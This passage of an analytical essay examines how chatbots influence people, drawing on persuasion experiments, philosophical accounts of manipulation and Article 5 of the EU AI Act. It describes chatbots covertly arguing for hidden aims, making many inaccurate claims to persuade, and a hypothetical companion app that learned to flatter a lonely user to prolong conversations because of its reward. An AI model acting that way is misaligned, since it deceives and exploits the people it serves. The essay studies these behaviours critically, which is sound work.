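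The warning changes the user's beliefs, as deception does, but makes them more accurate. It removes no option, changes no payoff and need not rely on a mental shortcut. Burr and colleagues include only trading and nudging under persuasion, and the warning does not clearly fit either. One could stretch trading to cover the warning, because both sides gain, but not to cover a chatbot that argues for a tax cut on its deployer's behalf. A voter who changes their mind after hearing good reasons may gain nothing else from the conversation. Argument, meaning influence through true information and reasons that a person can assess, therefore needs a category of its own.

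### How much information moves people

The best evidence on argument by chatbots comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. They told each model to change the person's mind using one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and appealing to the person's moral values moved them less. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

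Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a deployer who combined the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points. The model would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

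The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

It is also unclear how much the true claims persuaded people as arguments. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and few people could check 22 claims in that time. Some may have used the number of facts as a heuristic for the strength of the case, and an agent that relies on this heuristic is nudging. Researchers could separate the effects of argument and nudging by giving some people true but irrelevant facts.

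Francesco Salvi and co-authors ran a smaller experiment for *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its view were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. If a human debater had an even chance of achieving this, GPT-4's chance would be about 65%. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. The 81.7% figure compares GPT-4 with people, not with GPT-4 lacking the data, so it doesn't show how much the data added. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a better guide to what personalisation adds, because it was far larger and directly compared the results with and without personal data.

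Chatbots can change what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found sizeable effects on signing real petitions and giving money to charity.

In all these experiments, the chatbot was already trying to persuade people when they began using it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some versions covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other people used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

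Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point in the hidden version and 21 in the open one. The hidden version had few opportunities to persuade, because 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned the policy, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their views moved by an average of about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The open conversation also had an advantage because people gave their views immediately afterwards.

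A shopping assistant does not lack such opportunities, because the user raises the subject by asking for a flight or a book. The results from Velez and colleagues are therefore less reassuring about sales than about politics.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is not one of the four types of influence, though many people would call a chatbot manipulative if it secretly argued about basic income. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

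Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), divided influence into coercion, manipulation and persuasion. Persuasion appeals to reason. Coercion uses a threat so severe that the person cannot resist it. Manipulation covers the large area in between, and can work by changing people's options, the information they have or their psychological state. This scheme gives argument its own category but counts deception, most nudges and even some attractive offers as manipulation.

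*Online Manipulation* (2018), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation more narrowly, as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides.

In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) considers Robert Noggle's account the most significant. Roughly, Noggle holds that people manipulate someone when they try to give that person beliefs, desires or emotions that they themselves regard as faulty. Iago manipulates Othello because he stirs up jealousy that he knows is unfounded.

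A guilt trip is a good test of these accounts. Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists it as a common tactic. Suppose a man tells a friend who wants to go home that he will be all alone, after everything he has done for her. She sees exactly what he is doing, feels bad and stays.

This is manipulation under Faden and Beauchamp's scheme, since he neither reasoned with her nor made an irresistible threat, but not under the hidden-influence view, because nothing is hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) use guilt trips as a counterexample to that view in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. A defender could reply that the man is probably hiding something, perhaps that he is less upset than he seems. But if he really is that upset, most people would still call it a guilt trip.

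Noggle's account gives the most convincing answer. The man is reminding her of an obligation if she had promised to stay and he thinks she ought to feel guilty, but he is manipulating her if he knows that she owes him nothing. Whether he acts wrongly may be a separate question, since a forthcoming paper by Achs argues that guilt-tripping is sometimes permissible.

The same account is the hardest to apply to software, because a recommender has no view about what its users ought to feel. We could consider its designers' views instead, but they may never have thought about guilt if the program learned its methods by trial and error.

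### Four measures for software

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified four things that a definition of manipulation might include and considered how to measure each, but did not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence the user if doing so would increase its reward during training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking for a path from the system's action, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. For example, if a companion app is rewarded for long conversations, a compliment might improve the user's mood and so keep them chatting longer. Finding an incentive does not show that the system acts on it.

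In this account, a system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective, whether or not it has a mind. One possible test is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects, much like the counterfactual test for intention in deception. If compliments no longer prolonged conversations, and the chatbot stopped giving them after further training, that would be evidence that it had given them to prolong conversations.

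Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people whether they are aware of this, but the question itself may make them suspicious. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22% of readers who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those readers were right 80% of the time when they named the books it had favoured, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias at all.

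Influence harms a person if they would have been better off without it, so measuring harm requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether manipulation has to be harmful, since people might benefit from a manipulative nudge.

They do think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is persuaded, and someone who knows but does not agree is coerced. Oddly, the friend who saw through the guilt trip and stayed reluctantly would then count as coerced, although she could have walked out.

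*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how a chatbot's hidden incentives change users' beliefs. In it, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday subjects such as investing, privacy and loneliness, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on it, or beneficial. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief.

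Shen and colleagues then tried several existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion in text. Most methods' scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the best correlated at only 0.14. Language models that read the conversation and predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. A regulator who searched transcripts for manipulative phrases could therefore miss the conversations that changed people's beliefs most. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, treats manipulative cues as a sign of harm in the process and changes in belief or behaviour as a sign of harm in the outcome, and measures them separately.

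If manipulation depends on being hidden, exposing it should weaken it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) with 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, the screen named the tactic in each manipulative reply, highlighted the relevant words and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. Those people moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, while the others moved 15.3 points.

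This effect is much larger than that of the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment. The explanations showed how each sentence was supposed to work, rather than just that someone had paid. They also came with a general warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, which may have made people distrust everything it told them. The method would be hard to use on a real product because the screen took its information from the chatbot's plans. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's answers hardly matched theirs.

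### The flattering companion

Suppose a lonely user tells a companion app that they are about to leave for choir practice. The app replies that they are the most thoughtful person it knows and that few people would understand them as well as it does. The user stays for another hour and misses the practice. The app learned to flatter people without being told to, because its training rewarded long conversations. The user knows that the app is a program and could have closed it at any time.

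The last column of the table supposes that the app had first explained that it pays compliments because they keep people talking.

| Scheme | Verdict on the flattery | If the app had explained itself |
|---|---|---|
| Burr and colleagues | Nudging, and also deception if the user takes the praise for an honest judgment | Still nudging |
| Faden and Beauchamp | Psychological manipulation | Still manipulation if it works through flattery and not reasons |
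| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Manipulation, if the app can act intentionally | Not manipulation |
| Noggle | Unclear for the app, but manipulation by a designer who chose praise they knew to be undeserved | No change |
| Carroll and colleagues | Clear incentive, probably covert, with intent and harm still to be shown | Less covert, so persuasion if the user agrees to it and coercion if not |

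The views disagree most about openness. If the app honestly explains its influence, it is not manipulative under the hidden-influence view, but the explanation makes little difference to how Faden and Beauchamp classify it. Their scheme also concerns intentional acts, so software that flatters users without anyone having planned it is a problem for them too.

The explanation might not weaken the flattery much. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that such systems invite people to experience their words as if they came from a person, even when people do not believe this. A compliment can still feel good, just as a film can frighten people who know it is fiction.

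If the user had no plans that evening and enjoyed the conversation, only the table's verdict on harm, one of Carroll and colleagues' four measures, would change. But harm is the measure that matters most under European law.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans an AI system if four conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
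2. The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the technique need not be manipulative or deceptive. A chatbot that openly pushes ruinous loans on people in debt could therefore break the second rule even if everything it told them was true. Both rules have applied since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover,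 whichever is higher.

Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which Franklin and colleagues quote, also covered "known or predicted personality traits", but the final law does not. The second rule might still protect an isolated pensioner if the app exploited a weakness due to their age.

The word "purposefully" seems to give companies a defence. If a chatbot learned to flatter people because long conversations earned it more reward, the company can argue that nobody had this purpose. Franklin and colleagues propose interpreting the word in terms of incentive, intent and covertness. Under this reading, a systematic pattern in the system's behaviour can show a purpose even if no person had it.

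The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take a similar approach. They cover techniques that objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, and recognise that a system can learn such techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. But the guidelines are not binding. Freshfields, a law firm, points out that the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on interpretation, and it could give "purposefully" more weight.

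The requirement of significant harm is probably the greater obstacle. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the affected people are. Months of withdrawal from friends might qualify, but one missed choir practice would not. A regulator would also have to show that the app was likely to cause the withdrawal, which could be hard because people who are already lonely may use such apps more.

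*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) argues that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time but is unlikely to prevent it in long relationships with chatbots, where each conversation seems insignificant. Krook also doubts that telling users they are talking to an AI will protect them, since they can become attached to it anyway. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would leave the rules on manipulation and disclosure unchanged.

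### Describing influence and judging it

A defender of the four types could reply that the types describe influence without judging it, unlike theories of manipulation. Flattery is a nudge whether it keeps a lonely person from choir practice or gets someone to see a doctor. Whether it is wrong in either case depends on factors such as the harm, the person's consent and how vulnerable they are.

This reply is good but limited. "Manipulation" usually both describes and condemns, so people who disagree about whether the app did wrong will also disagree about whether the word applies. They could still agree that the app influenced the user through flattery and that the user was free to leave. An investigator could establish those facts from the app's records and an experiment, without first choosing between Susser's and Noggle's accounts. Description is harder to separate from blame with "coercion"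 and "deception", which also express blame in ordinary speech. Calling an unskippable advert coercive sounds like an accusation even if the framework's definition implies no blame.

The reply does not justify leaving out a category for argument, because giving someone reasons is a way of influencing them. The simplest fix is to make argument a third branch of persuasion, beside trading and nudging. An agent would then be arguing to the extent that its information is true and would still convince the user after they had time to check it. A chatbot that makes 22 claims in a short conversation, nearly a third of them false, would often fail that test.
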